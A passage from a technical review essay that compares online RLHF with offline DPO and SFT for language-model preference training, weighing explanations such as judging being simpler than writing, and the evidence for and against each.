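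Offline DPO may also fail to keep the policy near the reference model, as *The Importance of Online Data* argues. Swamy and colleagues reply that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO had not fully closed the gap in earlier work, and that both their versions used the same form of regularisation. However, the same formula can restrain a policy differently when the training answers differ. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) still attributes poor regularisation to off-policy data, while reporting that differences in data coverage and quality could not convincingly explain the gap.

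Reward models might also make better use of varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. On this data, online DPO starting from the SFT model only matched offline DPO, but an online round after offline DPO still helped. They conclude that the online advantage does not depend on varied data. However, the first result fits equally well with the idea that a model learns more from its own answers, because the online advantage disappeared once the offline pairs also came from the model. The second experiment had no control with an extra offline pass, so longer training may have contributed to the improvement.

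Finally, they compared three judges built from the same network and trained on the same comparisons. An ordinary reward model ranked held-out pairs most accurately, a policy used as a judge came second, and a DPO policy judging relative to its reference model came last. The more accurate judges were also better at picking the best of many summaries. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already found that DPO's built-in reward was consistently worse than an ordinary reward model. It is unclear why the same network judges better when it outputs a single score.

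### Judging may be simpler than writing

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues favour has three premises:

- A good judge is simpler than a good writer, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one.
- Neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even if they could represent complicated ones.
- Reinforcement learning returns only policies that are best according to some judge. If the judge is simple, this rules out most policies.

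Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF is equivalent to fitting the comparisons directly while considering only policies that are optimal for a simple judge. Offline DPO, by contrast, searches among all the policies the network can represent. The proof assumes that the policy network can represent the optimal policy for the chosen judge and that the reward implied by the best policy in the restricted set is itself simple. On this account, the policy and the judge may be able to represent the same functions, but simple judges are easier to learn from limited data than the policies that are optimal for them.

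A policy is more complicated than a judge because it has to account for the possible endings at every token, while a judge only has to score finished answers. Suppose an answer can begin with "The", which leads to two possible endings with rewards of 2 and 0, or with "It", which leads to one ending with a reward of 1.5. With an entropy bonus, the best policy weights each first word by all its possible endings. "The" gets a weight of $e^2+e^0=8.4$ and "It" gets $e^{1.5}=4.5$, so the policy chooses "The" 65 percent of the time.

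As evidence for the first premise, Swamy and colleagues report that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as reward models of the same size, and that larger ones did no better. This is consistent with judging summaries being a simple task, but the amount or quality of the comparison data could also have limited the reward models.

### Removing the gap between judging and writing

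If this explanation is right, online training should have no advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created this situation in two ways.

One experiment used summaries shortened to two words, which left the policy little to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. With these short summaries, an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by only about 1 point.

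They then made the judge more complicated by using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A perfect judge would need the reference summary for every post, and having it would make writing the best summary trivial. The online round did not help, although a second pass of offline DPO improved the score slightly.

These results are the best evidence for the explanation, but other accounts could predict them too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better and offline DPO has less opportunity to drift towards answers no one has judged. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model did not have access to the reference summary for a new post, so its scores may have been too inaccurate for online training to help, regardless of why it normally does.

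Another test is to vary the amount of data. With enough comparisons, offline DPO should learn the policy fully and the gap should disappear. Swamy and colleagues found that the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the share of the dataset used. They suggest that even the full dataset is much too small to close it, which is possible, but the prediction remains unconfirmed.

### Does a judge have to learn to write?

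In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this account. They agree that DPO policies often rank answers less accurately than ordinary reward models, but prove that a policy can rank them perfectly without learning to write correct ones. It can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while making correct answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as they were at the start. If $\delta$ equals $\beta$, this factor is about 2.7, so a policy whose chance of writing a correct answer rises from one in a billion to less than three in a billion can still rank every pair correctly.

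One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is thought to be hard. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, Pythia-1B used as a DPO-style judge ranked 99.3 percent of new pairs correctly but could not write a single valid route. An ordinary reward model ranked 98.0 percent of the pairs correctly.

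Razin and colleagues think DPO-style judges do worse than ordinary reward models because they rely too much on exact wording. They trained both kinds of judge to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. Both were always right on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model was still always right, but the DPO-style judge was right only about 2 percent of the time. After training on UltraFeedback, the ordinary reward model was more accurate on data similar to the training set (75.2 against 64.6 percent) and on reworded or translated answers (66.5 against 60.2 percent). But the DPO-style judge was more accurate on maths and code (72.0 against 62.1 percent), so ordinary reward models do not always generalise better.

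This weakens the argument from the three judges' accuracy, because reliance on wording could explain the same ranking. It does not refute the broader explanation, because a DPO policy eventually has to write answers as well as rank them, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty may still explain why RLHF produces better policies.

### When the models cannot represent the same functions

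Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the premise that the two sets of functions match. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, then ask which method gets a higher true reward after the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
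| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

They tested the unequal cases on GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but online DPO won when they froze most of the reward model. Whether RLHF is better can therefore depend on whether the policy or the reward model is weaker.

Shi and colleagues also support the idea that a reward takes less data to learn than a policy. In their theoretical example, answers have two tokens and $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect part of the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the error is of order $k\log d/n$ for a reward model that exploits this simplicity and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the first is about a third of the second, ignoring constants. But fitting this reward model requires a search over possible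 sets of features, which is impractical when there are many. The guaranteed error of a practical alternative is larger than DPO's at the sample sizes where DPO's lower limit applies.

Their experiment is more encouraging. Ordinary reward models trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset judged responses more accurately than DPO policies did, and their advantage was larger with less data.

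Larger policies may also need online training less. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code and found that GRPO's lead over offline DPO fell from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 points at 14 billion. This was RLVR, so GRPO received a correct label for each new answer, which makes its lead less puzzling than RLHF's.

### Why RLHF might beat SFT

A simpler explanation for why preference training might beat SFT is that people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. A labeller who could not write a funny story may still know which of two stories is funnier. Chaudhari and colleagues describe SFT as copying behaviour that people like and RLHF as inferring the goal behind it. Comparisons may therefore contain information that demonstrations lack. But this can't explain why online training beats offline DPO, since both use the same comparisons.

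Reinforcement learning can also improve on SFT without human comparisons. The demonstrations themselves can supply a reward, and some theory suggests that this uses them more efficiently. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) summarises a theorem by Setlur and colleagues for experts who solve the same problem in different ways. With $n$ examples, the reward lost through imitation shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, while a method that learns a judge to supply the reward can achieve $1/n$. With a hundred times as much data, the first loss would fall at most tenfold, while the second could fall a hundredfold.

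Wiliński and colleagues trained the original model with a classifier-based reward learned from demonstrations. This beat SFT with 500 demonstrations, but with 4,000, SFT had the higher win rate, 79.0 percent to 72.1 percent. The reversal fits the explanation that Swamy and colleagues favour, because a simple judge should have its largest advantage when data are scarce.

However, the classifier used helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter model as well as the demonstrations, and those scores may have supplied much of the useful information. Maximising the two scores directly worked about as well from the same starting point, with a win rate of 72.4 percent. After SFT, the classifier's reward did clearly better, so the demonstrations seem to have added something beyond the scores.

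Wang and colleagues also used outside information. They rewarded answers for being close in meaning to the demonstrations, and they measured that similarity with a separate pretrained model. Their method beat SFT on open-ended requests but not on every test. With demonstrations from the Tülu dataset, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.2 percent on HumanEval after SFT, but 56.7 or 62.8 percent after reinforcement learning, depending on the similarity model.

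Negative examples are another possible advantage of preference training over SFT, but they don't always change the average update. Swamy and colleagues studied SPIN, a method that raises the probability of a demonstration and lowers that of the model's own answer. They prove that with a linear loss, SPIN has exactly the same average update as SFT, because the log-probability gradients of the model's own answers average to zero.

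The result does not cover ordinary DPO, whose loss is not linear, or rejected answers from another source. In the Olmo 3 experiment, DPO improved a model when the rejected answers came from a weaker model, while SFT on the same preferred answers made it worse. Rejected answers can therefore help if the way they are chosen contains information.

The usual argument for online training in robotics is that a learner has to practise recovering from its own mistakes, because perfect demonstrations never show recovery. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models, because a model can't delete a token it has written. But a model that reasons at length can correct an error in a later sentence. Online training can also reveal where the model ranks its own answers wrongly, as Zhao and colleagues point out, though only for the kinds of answers it already writes.

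Summaries of at most 53 tokens give a model little chance to recover from mistakes, so these experiments barely test this explanation. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on long conversations and tasks with many steps, because planning makes writing a response harder relative to judging one. Learning to recover from mistakes should also matter more on such tasks, so a larger advantage there would not show which explanation is right.
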